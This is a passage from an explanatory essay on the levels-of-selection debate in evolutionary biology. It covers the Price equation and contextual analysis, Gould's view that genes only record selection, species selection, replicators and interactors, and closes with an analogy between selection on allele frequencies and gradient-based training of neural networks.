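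w = a + β₁z + β₂Z + e,

where a is a constant and e is whatever the line leaves unexplained. The coefficient β₁ estimates how fitness changes with an organism's own trait when the group's average stays the same, and β₂ estimates how it changes with the group's average when the organism's own trait stays the same. The change due to individual selection is then β₁ × Var(z), and the change due to group selection is β₂ × Var(Z).

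The Price split gives the wrong answer when groups make no difference to fitness. Suppose tall organisms have 12 offspring and short ones have 10, whatever group they belong to, and one group of 100 has 20 tall members while another has 80. The second group grows faster, so the Price split assigns more than a third of the change to group selection. Contextual analysis assigns none, because β₂, the effect of the group's composition on individual fitness, is zero. Averaging fitness across the groups is harmless here, because a tall organism's fitness is 12 in both.

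Sober and Wilson avoid this mistake by counting organisms as a group with respect to a trait only if one member's trait affects the fitness of the others. In this example, nobody's height affects anyone else's fitness, so there are no groups for selection to act on.

Even with that definition, the methods give different results for soft selection, in which every group produces the same number of offspring. Okasha's example has five groups of ten organisms, containing one, two, five, eight and nine small members. Limited resources restrict each group to 20 offspring, and large members take more than their share. A small organism has no offspring in the first two groups, one in the third, 1.25 in the fourth and about 1.6 in the fifth, where it has only one large competitor. The overall share of small organisms falls from 50 to 29 per cent.

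| Spreading or declining trait | Price: within groups | Price: between groups | Contextual: individual | Contextual: group | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism | −0.014 | +0.030 | −0.022 | +0.038 | +0.016 |
| Tallness | +0.029 | +0.016 | +0.045 | 0 | +0.045 |
| Smallness, under soft selection | −0.21 | 0 | −0.35 | +0.14 | −0.21 |

The Price split gives no group selection in the last row because all the groups are equally productive. Contextual analysis gives some group selection because both large and small organisms do better among small neighbours.

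Okasha prefers contextual analysis, though he accepts that group selection without differences in group fitness sounds strange. He explains the oddity by distinguishing two meanings of group fitness, the number of organisms a group contributes to the next generation and the number of new groups it founds. If the aim is to explain the number of new groups, selection between groups requires groups to differ in that number. Both statistical methods instead use the number of organisms, and the two sides dispute whether group selection requires groups to differ in that measure.

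People can agree about who ate what in the five groups and still disagree about whether to call it group selection. Contextual analysis is more useful for showing whether an organism's neighbours affect its success, and the Price split is more useful for showing whether some groups out-produce others. Neither method proves causation. If the groups with more altruists also had better soil, β₂ could be positive without altruism helping anyone.

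The altruist example also counts against Wimsatt's additivity criterion. A group's output rises linearly with its share of altruists, so all the variance in group fitness is additive, yet both methods yield a component of group selection. Okasha finds a narrower use for the criterion. If fitness depends only on an organism's own trait, as with height, the variance in group fitness must be additive. On the contextual approach, non-additive variance is therefore a sign of a group effect, but additive variance doesn't rule one out.

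### Treating a genotype as a group of two

A genotype is mathematically like a group with two members, so the same methods apply to alleles. By the Price split, selection occurs between genes only when the two alleles in a heterozygote leave unequal numbers of copies, as the mouse *t* allele and the alternative allele do. Parents with the AS genotype pass on A and S equally often, so all the selection in the sickle-cell case is between genotypes. Sober and Wilson accept this consequence.

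Sober and Wilson's criterion conflicts with Sober and Lewontin's test, however. The two disagree about the earlier harmful allele, each copy of which lowers fitness by 0.1, if heterozygotes pass on both alleles equally. The allele's effect is uniform, so by Sober and Lewontin's test it is legitimate to average its fitness over genotypes. By Sober and Wilson's criterion, all the selection is between genotypes, and the average conceals this.

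Okasha suggests in *The "averaging fallacy" and the levels of selection* that recognizing an ambiguity in "genic selection" might reconcile the two criteria. The phrase can mean competition between alleles inside one organism, in which the harmful allele takes no part. It can also mean selection between organisms in which an allele has a consistent effect, and the harmful allele is a clear case of this. A biologist who calls averaging a fallacy therefore has to specify which kind of genic selection the average is supposed to demonstrate.

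Contextual analysis gives stranger results for genes. In another of Okasha's examples, AA organisms contribute 16 gene copies to the next generation, AB organisms contribute 12 (8 of A and 4 of B), and BB organisms contribute 8. Each A allele therefore leaves eight copies and each B allele four, whatever its partner. Contextual analysis thus puts all the selection at the level of the gene, even though AA organisms are twice as fertile as BB organisms.

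Okasha's explanation is that we derive fitness in opposite directions in the two cases. We calculate a group's fitness from the survival and reproduction of its member organisms. With genes, the organism's reproduction comes first, and we calculate an allele's fitness from the number of offspring that inherit it. Learning that a group affects its members' fitness is therefore informative, but it is hardly surprising that a genotype affects the fitness of its alleles. He concludes that a criterion can work for groups without working for genes. A critic of genic selection would dispute part of this, since a genic selectionist needn't agree that the organism's fitness comes first.

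### Whether levels can be independent

Sober and Wilson compared selection within and between groups to people pushing a billiard ball in different directions. Bourrat (2024), in *Independence and the Levels of Selection*, objects that the people's pushes all act at one level, whereas a group consists of its members. A better comparison would be to the friction on the ball and the friction on its atoms, which nobody thinks could be independent.

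Okasha had answered a similar argument in 2006. He argued that a group's fitness must depend on something about its members, but not necessarily on their fitness. An animal's reproductive success, for example, doesn't depend on how many cells it has. Bourrat replies that fitness is a long-run measure and that groups can't grow without limit. Altruists could not take over a population while groups of altruists died out, because the growing number of altruists would have to live in more and more groups.

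Both of Bourrat's assumptions are necessary. He grants that Okasha's argument would succeed if fitness were a short-run measure or if groups could hold any number of members. Tumour cells multiply faster than their neighbours for months while they are killing the animal, so success at the two levels diverges over that period, but the tumour dies when the animal does.

Bourrat still allows a weaker kind of independence, in which one can separate selection at two levels even though a group's fitness depends on its members' fitness. He argues that neither the Price split nor contextual analysis achieves this, and proposes a different division of the Price equation.

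The altruist example shows the difficulty with the Price split, because raising the cost of altruism from one offspring to two changes both components. Altruists fall further behind their selfish neighbours, by 2.05 offspring instead of 1.05. The strength of selection between groups also changes, because each altruist adds only three offspring to its group's total instead of four. Contextual analysis does better here, since a change in cost affects β₁ and leaves the estimated benefit of altruistic neighbours the same, apart from the scaling by mean fitness.

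Krupp doubts that statistics alone can identify the level of selection, because there are several ways to divide the same total change. He recommends finding out how a trait affects fitness and then choosing a method that matches. For these altruists, that means measuring what each one gives up and identifying which members of its group benefit.

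## Gould's case that organisms and species are selected while genes record the result

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould also thought that biologists should identify the level of selection by finding what interacts with the environment. He argued that genes hardly ever do, because they are inside organisms, and that selection therefore rarely acts on them, whatever their average fitness. He held this view from the 1977 essay "Caring Groups and Selfish Genes" to *The Structure of Evolutionary Theory* (2002), but in that time he changed his mind about what selection acts on instead of genes.

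### The 1977 essay

*Unit of Selection*, a blog post by Idiomdrottning, reproduces much of Gould's essay. Gould adopted the philosopher David Hull's summary that genes mutate, individuals are selected, and species evolve. On this view, only organisms are units of selection, except in a few special cases where groups might be.

Gould's main objection to Dawkins was that selection can act only on bodies, not directly on genes. He added that bodies don't divide into parts that match single genes. In a passage quoted on the website AZ Quotes, he wrote that there is no gene "for" a left kneecap, because hundreds of genes help to build most body parts and the environment affects what those genes do. According to *A Crash Course in Multi-Level Selection Theory* (2012), Dawkins answered in a 1989 endnote that Gould's reasoning was "wrong but interesting".

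Gould objects that selection acts on bodies rather than directly on genes, and that it takes many genes to build a body part. These objections are independent. Even if a single gene made a moth dark, with no help from other genes, a bird would still see the moth and not the gene. Building a kneecap would still take hundreds of genes even if birds could see DNA.

### The mature argument

Gould and Lloyd (1999), in *Individuality and adaptation across levels of selection*, give the clearest version of the argument. It has three premises and a conclusion:

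- Natural selection is a causal process, so whatever it acts on must cause differences in reproductive success.
- An entity causes such differences by interacting with its environment through its traits, as an interactor does.
- Genes seldom interact with the environment in this way, whereas organisms nearly always do.
- Therefore, most changes in gene frequency record selection on something else and are not caused by selection on genes.

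Genic selectionists often base their case on copying. The philosopher Helena Cronin did so in a book that Gould reviewed for The New York Review of Books in 1992. She argued that selection is about the survival of things that make copies of themselves. A sexual organism passes on only half its genes to each offspring, while a gene usually passes on an exact copy, so she concluded that only genes are serious candidates for units of selection.

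Gould replied that genes are not the only things that reproduce faithfully enough to be selected. When a species splits, its daughter species resemble it more than they resemble any other species, as dogs resemble ancestral wolves. Gould and Lloyd later required only that offspring be more like their parents than like other members of the parents' generation, a condition that sexual organisms also meet.

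His other reply was that faithful copying doesn't make something a cause. The hitchhiking example supports this. The neutral allele N was copied as faithfully as its neighbour B and also spread, but only B affected survival.

### Why genes keep the best records

Gould thought people were drawn to genic selectionism because genes really are the best place to keep a record of evolution. But he wrote in the review that "scribes are not agents, and bookkeeping is not causality".

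Gould and Lloyd give two reasons why genes are such a good record of selection. Genes last for many generations almost unchanged, so biologists can count them over long periods. Genes are also at the bottom of a hierarchy in which they are parts of organisms, organisms are parts of populations, and populations are parts of species. If a species dies out, its organisms and their genes are lost too, but a gene can multiply inside organisms without affecting how well the organisms or their species do. A record of genes therefore includes changes that start at any level.

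In the review, Gould imagined a lineage of cats with two groups of five species. The groups compete as species, and after 10 million years group A is extinct and group B has 15 species. If all the species have equal populations, and every cat in group B has an allele that no cat in group A has, the allele's frequency in the lineage rises from 50 to 100 per cent, although it hasn't changed within any species. The frequency would rise by the same amount if a volcano had destroyed group A.

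The gene-level record is less complete than Gould claimed. He and Lloyd say that a change at a higher level must also change the frequencies at every level below it, but at the sickle-cell equilibrium, selection continues while the frequencies of A and S stay the same. This helps Gould's conclusion, since genes can't be causing selection that doesn't change their frequencies. However, it weakens his explanation of why genes are the natural place to keep the record.

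### Selection at several levels

By 1992 Gould no longer believed that selection acts only on organisms. He had begun to move away from that view by 1977, when he and the palaeontologist Niles Eldredge published a paper that used the idea of selection between species.

Gould and Lloyd hold that anything selection acts on must have a beginning, an end and enough stability in between. It must also have offspring that resemble it, and interact with its environment in a way that affects how many offspring it has. They think things at five levels can meet these conditions.

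| Level | When selection can act on it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Gene | When it can multiply within an organism | A "jumping gene" that inserts copies of itself elsewhere on the chromosomes |
| Cell lineage | When the organism fails to suppress it | Cancer |
| Organism | Almost always | A dark moth in a sooty wood |
| Deme (local population) | Under conditions that occur fairly often | A group with many altruists |
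| Species | Nearly always | A snail species that often splits |

Gould and Lloyd argue that species don't need to be built like organisms to be selected. An organism has a skin and interdependent organs, and it would die if some of its cells multiplied at the expense of the rest. A species holds together because its members breed only with each other, and it can tolerate competition among them.

They also separate selection from adaptation. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's examples, selection made existing dark moths more common without producing a new design, while in Darwin's finches it built new beak shapes over many generations. If selection can occur without producing a new design, the rarity of complex species-level adaptations is not evidence that species are never selected.

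### Sorting and selection

In *The hierarchical expansion of sorting and selection* (1986), the palaeontologist Elisabeth Vrba and Gould gave the bookkeeping charge a more precise vocabulary. Sorting is any difference in birth and death rates among the members of a population, whatever the cause. Selection is one possible cause. They pointed out that sorting at one level can result from selection at that level, above it or below it, or from chance.

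In the cat example, genes are sorted because species are selected. On this view, a genic selectionist sees that genes have been sorted and wrongly infers that they have been selected. The distinction is close to Sober's between selection of and selection for, but it also concerns the level at which the cause lies.

The same mistake is possible with species. Vrba studied two groups of African antelopes that had gained and lost species at different rates. She attributed the difference to the effects of natural selection on individual antelopes, so the species had been sorted but not selected.

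### Larvae and the number of snail species

Some marine snails have larvae that drift in the plankton, while others brood their young. Drifting larvae mix the genes of distant populations. Populations of brooding snails are more isolated, so they more often become separate species, but these species also die out more often. In the volute family, species that tolerate only a narrow range of conditions have completely replaced those that tolerate a wide range, and the narrow-range species are usually brooders.

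Short-lived species can come to outnumber long-lived ones if they split often enough. Suppose, using invented numbers, that in every million years a brooding species has a 25 per cent chance of splitting in two and a 20 per cent chance of dying out, while a drifting species has an 8 per cent chance of splitting and a 10 per cent chance of dying out. Brooding species then last 5 million years on average and drifting species last 10. If there are 20 of each at the start, we should expect about 53 brooding species and 13 drifting ones after 20 million years. Brooders go from 50 to 80 per cent of the species, even if brooding doesn't affect how many offspring a snail leaves within its own species.

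Whether this counts as species selection depends on the definition. In the 1980s Gould required an emergent character, a trait that comes from how a species is organised and isn't just a total or average of its members' traits. Larval type seems not to meet this requirement, because it is a trait of individual snails. Critics could therefore say the trend is a side effect of selection on organisms.

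Lloyd and Gould (1993), in *Species selection on variability*, replaced this requirement with emergent fitness. A biologist works out how much of each species' success is explained by the success of its individual organisms. If a difference between species remains and depends on some trait of the species, selection is acting on species. That trait can be a simple average. In the invented example, individual success explains none of the rise from 50 to 80 per cent, so the whole rise is due to species selection.

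Lloyd and Gould replied to critics that a lineage that frequently splits contains more genetic variety, so some of its branches are more likely to survive a change in the environment. But variety across many species is a property of the whole lineage, so this argument supports selection between lineages better than selection between species. A simpler answer is that one brooding snail in a species with drifting larvae would not isolate its population. Isolation requires nearly all the snails to brood, so the rate of splitting depends on what the species is like as a whole.

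Variability within a species gives them a stronger case. A species in which some members tolerate heat and others tolerate cold may survive a change in climate that would wipe out a uniform species. This variability can't be a trait of a single organism because it consists of differences among members.

A rise in the number of brooding species isn't enough to show species selection. Lieberman and Vrba (2005), in *Stephen Jay Gould on species selection*, describe another group of snails, the turritellids, in which the share of species without drifting larvae has also grown. A reconstruction of their family tree showed that this happened mainly because drifting species repeatedly evolved into non-drifting ones and rarely changed back. If 10 of 20 drifting species did this while 20 non-drifting species stayed the same, the non-drifting share would rise from 50 to 75 per cent without any species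 splitting or dying out.

Fisher accepted that species selection was possible but thought it must be too weak to matter, because organisms are born much more often than species. Lloyd and Gould replied that most species in the fossil record appear abruptly and then change little, a pattern that Eldredge and Gould had named punctuated equilibrium. Their reply depends on the evidence for that pattern. If selection on organisms rarely produces lasting change within a species, long-term trends have to come from differences in how often species split and die out.

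Gould wrote in 2002 that "no other subject in evolutionary theory has so engaged and confused me" as species selection. He preferred the emergent-fitness criterion partly because it is hard to show from fossils that a trait is emergent. Lieberman and Vrba object that, in sexual species, all non-random sorting caused by inherited differences involves emergent fitness. If so, the antelopes would count as species selection after all, and the new criterion would remove much of the distinction Vrba and Gould drew in 1986.

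### If every gene had a uniform effect

Sober and Lewontin objected to genic selection when a gene's effect changes direction from one context to another. Gould's objection doesn't depend on such changes. The earlier harmful allele lowers fitness by 0.1 per copy in every carrier, so Sober and Lewontin's objection doesn't apply to it. Gould's still does because, in his view, organisms are the things that live, die and reproduce, and the allele's decline records what happens to them.

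A jumping gene that multiplies in most animals but is destroyed in those with a defence against it would fail the uniform-effect test. Gould could still accept that selection acts on it, because it succeeds or fails through its own interaction with its surroundings inside the animal.

Gould didn't always keep his objection separate from Sober and Lewontin's and Wimsatt's. In the 1992 review, he answered the claim that organisms' traits are only the results of genes by saying that most traits depend on interactions between genes and can't be predicted by adding up separate contributions. In a footnote, he defined emergence this way and concluded that selection on organisms can't be reduced to selection on genes. This argument is close to theirs and wouldn't work for an allele whose effects simply add up, but Gould and Lloyd's 1999 argument doesn't depend on it.

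### Genes as causes of differences

Genic selectionists can accept that birds see moths, not genes, because an allele can still help cause a moth's survival through its effect on colour.

Gould's point about kneecaps doesn't refute this, because a change in one gene can still make the difference between a dark wing and a pale one, even if building the wing takes hundreds of genes. Queller similarly argues in *The gene's eye view, the Gouldian knot, Fisherian swords* that a causal account of how selection changes one gene's frequency can leave out many causes of an organism's fitness.

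Without the argument from interactions between genes, Gould's case depends on the premise that selection acts only on what interacts with the environment directly and as a whole. Genic selectionists deny this premise, so Gould needs to give a reason for accepting it. It fits ordinary speech, since we say that a bird catches a moth, not an allele. But the bird sees the pigment on the moth's wings, which is only part of the moth. Gould can answer, as Brandon could, that the bird eats the whole moth. But when the moth fails to reproduce, the allele also fails to leave copies, so Gould still needs to explain why the moth's failure is selection and the allele's is only a record of it.

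Species make the premise harder to defend. A bird acts on a moth directly, but the sea affects a snail species only through its members. Their larvae drift or stay, the members mate or die, and the species splits or disappears as a result. Gould and Lloyd still count the species as interacting with its environment because its traits affect its success, even when those traits are only averages of its members' traits. If affecting success through its parts is enough for a species to count, they need to explain why affecting success through the body that contains it is not enough for a gene.

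## Separating what is copied from what interacts with the environment

Gould and Dawkins agreed that a bird catches a whole moth and that copies of the moth's genes can outlast it. In *The Replicator in Retrospect*, Godfrey-Smith (2000) describes them as stressing different parts of the same recipe for evolution. Dawkins was interested in what passes its structure down the generations, and Gould in what lives, dies and reproduces. If this is right, Gould could be correct that genes merely record the results of most selection, and Dawkins could still be correct that genes have a special place in evolution.

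### Replicators, vehicles and interactors

In *The Extended Phenotype* (1982), Dawkins defined a replicator as anything of which copies are made. The most successful replicators make many accurate copies and last a long time in the form of those copies. A short piece of chromosome can do all this, but a sexual organism can't because reproduction breaks up its genotype.

Dawkins narrowed the idea with two further distinctions, explained in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Units and Levels of Selection*. A germ-line replicator can have an unlimited line of descendants, like the DNA in a hen's egg but unlike the DNA in her wing. An active replicator has some influence on its own chance of being copied. Dawkins's candidates for the unit of selection are active germ-line replicators.

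This rules out the hitchhiking allele N, which spread without affecting any organism's fitness. It helps less with the sickle allele, S, which raises or lowers its own chances of being passed on depending on the allele it is paired with.

Dawkins called the body that carries replicators a vehicle, a machine "programmed to preserve and propagate the replicators" inside it. In 1980 Hull had proposed a different pair of terms, which Lloyd quotes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy:

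- A replicator is "an entity that passes on its structure directly in replication".
- An interactor is an entity that interacts "as a cohesive whole, directly with its environment", so that some replicators leave more copies than others.

In *Return of the group*, Sterelny calls it a mistake to treat "vehicle" and "interactor" as synonyms, as people often do. Hull used "interactor" for a general role in evolution, which a gene, an organism or a group might fill, whereas Dawkins used "vehicle" to describe what is distinctive about organisms. *Natural Selection Among Replicators, Interactors and Transactors*, by Bergandi, reports that Hull also worried that the word "vehicle" made organisms sound like "passive tools in the hands of all-powerful replicators".

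Hull and Dawkins also disagreed about replicators. Hull counted a bacterium as one, because it passes on its whole structure when it divides. Dawkins counted only the bacterium's genome, because an organism can't generally pass on changes to its body.

Hull dropped "directly" from both definitions in 1988. The word matters to Gould's case because neither a gene inside a body nor a species made up of its members meets the environment directly. Without it, both more easily qualify as interactors, and the definition of an interactor depends more on the vague phrase "as a cohesive whole".

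### Williams's separation of information from matter

Williams drew the line elsewhere, between information and physical objects. Nesse (1994), in *Why is group selection such a problem?*, quotes Williams's statement in his 1992 book *Natural Selection: Domains, Levels, and Challenges* that "a gene is not a DNA molecule" but the information the molecule encodes. Williams (1996), in *A Package of Information*, compares a gene to *Don Quixote*, which is the same book on paper or on tape. Hands and feet recur in every generation, but only the information for making them persists.

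On this view, asking whether selection acts on genes or organisms is a mistake, because genes are information and organisms are matter. A biologist should compare genes with genotypes, or organisms with groups. Williams thought that selection in sexual populations could work at only two levels of information, the gene and the gene pool. Among material things, it could work on individuals, families, insect colonies or whole populations. The genetic differences between insect colonies don't last long enough for selection to act on them as information, so competition between colonies is "recorded at the level of a gene".

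That is close to what Gould said, though Williams's 1966 book had made genic selectionism respectable. Williams still spoke of selection among genes, but he no longer treated it as competing with selection among organisms or colonies.

His division creates a problem for anyone who wants to treat genes as causes. Information has no mass or charge, so it can't stop a parasite from growing in a blood cell. Only the physical copies of a gene can do that. The philosopher James Griesemer raised a similar worry in 2005, when he argued that a theory of evolution without any reference to matter or structure may not explain causal connections in living things.

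### The sickle allele and the *t* allele

Under Hull's distinction, the alleles A and S pass on their structure in the sickle-cell case, but the genotype AS does not. A parent with the genotype AS passes on one allele or the other intact, while only half of the children of two AS parents have that genotype.

The next step is to find what interacts with the environment. Malaria parasites grow in a child's red blood cells, but the child survives or dies as a whole, so the child is the interactor. The last step connects the two roles by adding up the allele copies that are lost or survive with each child, which gives the change in the frequency of S. When an AA child dies of malaria, the population loses two copies of A, and when an AS child survives, one copy of each allele survives.

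The sickle-cell equilibrium, where selection continues without changing allele frequencies, shows an ambiguity in Hull's definition of an interactor. If replicators count as doing unequally well only when one allele increases in frequency relative to the other, no child is an interactor at equilibrium. We get the sensible result that children are interactors only if we compare individual copies of the alleles, since copies in AS children survive more often than those in AA or SS children.

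During sperm production, the mouse *t* allele is both the replicator and the interactor, unless one counts the sperm as the interactor. When two copies make a male sterile, the interactor is the mouse, and when sterility wipes out a group, the interactor is the group. The replicator is *t* in all three cases, so a biologist can't tell from the replicator alone which process is at work.

### Lloyd's four questions

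Lloyd thought that two roles were too few to sort out what people meant by "unit of selection", and Hull later endorsed her additions. Her 2024 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry sets out four questions:

- What interacts with its environment as a whole, so that replicators leave different numbers of copies?
- What gets copied or reproduces?
- What benefits from evolution in the long run?
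- What shows the adaptations that selection produces?

One of her examples shows why the first and last questions need separate answers. Breeders had spent years selecting individual hens for egg-laying, but progress stalled because the hens fought and many died. When breeders instead selected whole groups that got on well, egg production rose by up to 60 per cent in six generations. The group was clearly an interactor, since the breeders chose between groups, but that doesn't settle whether peacefulness is an adaptation of the group or of its hens.

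The table sorts the main positions by these questions.

| | Dawkins | Gould | Sober and Lewontin |
|---|---|---|---|
| What interacts? | Mostly organisms | Mostly organisms and species | Whatever has a uniform effect on fitness, often a combination of genes |
| What gets copied or reproduces? | Genes | Genes, organisms and species | Not in dispute |
| What benefits? | Genes | Not part of his argument | Not part of their argument |
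| What shows adaptations? | Organisms, for the good of their genes | Mostly organisms, but selection doesn't require adaptations | Not part of their argument |

Dawkins and Gould largely agree on the first row, at least about organisms. Lloyd argues that Dawkins was interested in the third question and knew from the beginning that it was different from the first. She cites Arvid Ågren's book *The Gene's-Eye View of Evolution* (2021) in support. If she is right, the bookkeeping objection does not address Dawkins's main claim.

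This reading is a little generous to *The Selfish Gene*. Dawkins used the rowing coach analogy to show how selection of individual genes could build a good team of genes, which is a claim about how selection works and not only about what benefits from it.

Distinguishing the four questions also doesn't resolve every disagreement. Sterelny and Kitcher answered the first question with genes, and wrote that their opponents' "targets of selection" do not exist. Sober and Lewontin asked the same question and gave a different answer.

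Godfrey-Smith explains why the disagreement remains. If an allele's average effect is a real causal power of the allele, biologists can describe nearly all the causes of evolution at the level of genes and need other interactors to explain very little, but they can't do this if the average distorts the causes. Hull's distinction therefore classifies the dispute about averages as one about interaction, but doesn't settle it.

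Godfrey-Smith also doubts that there is anything to discover about long-term benefit. Biologists can find out which entities survived and multiplied, and which ones a trait helped. Eyes help animals to see, and selection favoured eyes for that reason. In his view, no further fact makes genes the "ultimate beneficiaries", which is only a metaphor. The sickle-cell case supports him, since calling the allele the beneficiary instead of the child would change no prediction about who survives malaria.

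### Whether Dawkins accepts the price

With this distinction, we can still say that genes persist as copies and that evolutionary change accumulates in them, but not that selection acts on genes as such, except where a gene is also an interactor, as *t* can be. Persistence doesn't make a gene a cause of selection, as the example of the hitchhiking allele N showed.

In 1982 Dawkins seemed willing to accept this consequence. He wrote that the phenotypic effects of genes are "the proximal subjects of selection", and that the survival of replicators and the selection of vehicles are "two aspects of the same process". In The New York Review of Books, Gould pointed out that *The Extended Phenotype* opened by treating selection among genes and selection among organisms as equally valid descriptions. Gould called this a "fatal concession", because Dawkins had earlier claimed that the real causes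 were at the level of genes.

Dawkins later gave vehicles less importance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001), he wrote in 1994 that he had "coined the term 'vehicle' not to praise it but to bury it". His reason was that genes have effects outside the body that carries them. A spider's web is as much a result of the spider's genes as its legs are, so biologists can study the effects of genes without assuming that they come bundled into organisms.

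ProSocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection* gives a less friendly explanation, that Dawkins buried the concept of the vehicle when it failed to rule out group selection. That charge concerns his motives and doesn't affect the argument about webs. The argument shows that genes can act through things other than bodies, but it doesn't remove the need for something that interacts with the environment. Flies still hit the web, and the spider still eats or starves. Lloyd thinks Dawkins had a good case only against the assumption that every organism behaves in ways that spread its own genes, through its offspring and other relatives.

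Dawkins accepts that organisms and their traits interact with the environment, but not that this makes them the units of selection. He also gives genes a different causal role, saying that they start the causal chains leading to an organism's traits and "program" the result. Godfrey-Smith objects that being copied doesn't give anything that kind of control. A photocopy looks as it does because of the original page, but the machine does the copying. He suggests that "replicatee" would often be a better word than "replicator".

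### Selection without replicators

Dawkins's case for genes also assumes that selection needs replicators, but Godfrey-Smith argues that it doesn't. Lewontin's three conditions require offspring to resemble their parents more than they resemble other members of the parents' generation, and this resemblance can be slight.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the point with two kinds of organism that reproduce without mating. One has a size of 0.75 and leaves three offspring, and the other has a size of 1 and leaves four. The table compares perfect copying with two cases in which most offspring differ from their parent. It assumes equal starting numbers of each kind, so the initial average size is 0.875.

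| Inheritance | Sizes of the smaller parent's offspring | Sizes of the larger parent's offspring | Average size of all offspring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect copying | 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.893 |
| Slight resemblance | 0.8, 0.8, 0.95 | 0.8, 0.8, 1, 1 | 0.879 |
| Resemblance only on average | 0.5, 0.75, 1 | 0.75, 0.75, 1.25, 1.25 | 0.893 |

In the second row, selection accounts for all of the average's rise, which is only 0.004. If both parents had left equal numbers of offspring with the same average sizes as before, the population's average would have stayed at 0.875. In the last row, only one of the seven offspring matches its parent, but selection changes the average by exactly as much as it does with perfect copying.

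A defender of replicators can say that these cases mix selection with something like mutation, and that perfect copying shows selection in its pure form. That may be a useful way to define a pure case, but a defender who says this concedes that selection also happens in the mixed cases.

Selection may have happened before there were any genes. In *Selection without replicators*, Wilkins, Stanyon and Musgrave argue that early in the origin of life, when there were no replicators, the chemical reactions that were more stable or captured more raw material would have come to predominate. On their account, selection came before replicators and produced them.

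These arguments undermine the reasoning that organisms can't be units of selection because reproduction breaks up their genotypes. They don't show that genes are unimportant. Most inheritance on Earth depends on the copying of DNA and RNA, but Godfrey-Smith regards this as a fact about life here, not part of what selection is.

### Griesemer's reproducers

Griesemer proposed replacing replicators with a broader category, reproducers. A reproducer makes new individuals partly out of its own material, and these can develop until they can reproduce too. A mouse is a reproducer because its young grow from an egg and a sperm that were once part of their parents. Photocopying a page does not count as reproduction in this sense, because the copy contains no material from the original.

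Godfrey-Smith objects that requiring shared material excludes retroviruses such as HIV. These viruses copy their genetic sequence from RNA into DNA and back into RNA, and he sees no stage at which the new virus contains part of the old one. Griesemer replies that the old and new strands pair up during copying, and he counts this as material overlap. He has also said that his main concern is that parents cause their offspring. This claim is easier to defend, but it makes his idea less distinctive.

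Lloyd uses the broader term in her 2024 revision. Under it, organisms are as good an answer to her second question as genes are, and so are groups that found new groups. Genes may still be the most accurate long-term record, but they are not the only things in evolution that count as reproducing.

### Whether "interactor" is too vague

Sober and Wilson complained in 1994 that Hull's idea of an interactor wasn't precise enough to decide between rival candidates. Later critics have said that groups and other collections of organisms are not "cohesive" enough to count as interactors.

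Lloyd finds the complaint surprising, because biologists identify interactors with exact statistical methods, of which she prefers contextual analysis. She also thinks critics often expect an interactor to be organised like an organism. Hull's definition doesn't require this. The breeders' groups of hens affected which genes spread, whether or not the groups had organs or a division of labour.

This answers the critics who confuse interaction with adaptation. It is less convincing as a reply to Sober and Wilson, because the exact methods can give conflicting results, as contextual analysis and the Price equation did for soft selection. Heisler and Damuth themselves warned that contextual analysis "alone cannot demonstrate causal relationships". It is least helpful for choosing between genes and organisms, where Okasha found it gives strange results.

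## Reading a parameter's gradient as an average over contexts

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters, and each parameter's effect depends on the others. Training usually changes each parameter according to its average effect, much as selection changes an allele's frequency according to its carriers' average fitness.

Engineers train a network using a measure of how well it does, either a loss, which measures error, or a reward, which measures success. Suppose a network with a million parameters overestimates the price of a house by £20,000. Working out which parameters to change, and in which direction, is called credit assignment. The usual method is to calculate, for each parameter, how fast the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly and all the others stayed the same. The list of these rates is the gradient. The training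 program then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, or raises the reward if it is using one, and repeats the process many thousands of times.

### The slope of mean fitness

The geneticist Sewall Wright showed that selection at one locus also follows a slope. In the sickle-cell model, where p is the frequency of A and q the frequency of S, the population's mean fitness is

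p² × w(AA) + 2pq × w(AS) + q² × w(SS).

When p rises slightly, q falls by the same amount, so the slope of mean fitness against p is

2p × w(AA) + 2(q − p) × w(AS) − 2q × w(SS).

We can regroup this as

2 × [p × w(AA) + q × w(AS)] − 2 × [p × w(AS) + q × w(SS)].

The first bracket is the average fitness of A and the second is the average fitness of S. Therefore

w(A) − w(S) = ½ × the slope of mean fitness.

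LibreTexts' *One-Locus Models of Selection* gives two formulas for the change in p over one generation, and comparing them leads to the same identity:

change in p = pq × (w(A) − w(S)) / mean fitness

change in p = ½pq × slope / mean fitness.

The factor ½pq is the variance in genotypes' share of A alleles. Texas Tech University's *Selection (continued)* (2018) gives each genotype a value equal to this share, so AA is 1, AS is ½ and SS is 0. Selection therefore moves the population up the slope at a rate that depends on this variance.

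With the earlier genotype fitnesses and both alleles at 50 per cent, the average fitness of A is 0.325 higher than that of S, so the slope should be twice that, 0.65. Raising A to 51 per cent does raise mean fitness by about 0.0064, from 0.7625 to 0.7689. At the sickle-cell equilibrium, the slope is zero and mean fitness is 0.874, the highest possible under random mating. A population of only AS people would have a mean fitness of 1, but LibreTexts points out that it could not last, because AS parents also have AA and SS children.

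The identity requires random mating and constant genotype fitnesses. It fails for the imaginary population in which parasites adapt to the more common allele. When that allele is at 60 per cent, the difference in average fitness is −0.036, but half the slope is −0.072. In other cases the two can have opposite signs. In Sober and Wilson's example, altruists left fewer offspring than selfish members of the same group, although the group's output rose with its share of altruists.

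### A policy that can't coordinate

In machine learning, a policy is a rule for choosing actions, often with some randomness. Suppose a policy fills each of two slots with A or B, independently and with the same probability p of choosing A. It gets a reward of 1 if the slots differ and 0 if they match. The slots differ if the policy chooses A then B or B then A, so the expected reward is 2p(1 − p), and its slope with respect to p is 2 − 4p.

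| Probability of A | Average reward when a slot holds A | Average reward when a slot holds B | Expected reward | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.18 | 1.6 |
| 30% | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.42 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.42 | −0.8 |

Wright's identity holds in every row, because the difference between the two average rewards is half the slope. The expected reward equals the mean fitness of Sober and Lewontin's population with lethal homozygotes, in which each allele stays at 50 per cent while half of every generation dies. Similarly, a policy that chooses A with a probability of 50 per cent has a gradient of zero, yet half of its attempts fail. A policy that always chose A for the first slot and B for the second would never fail.

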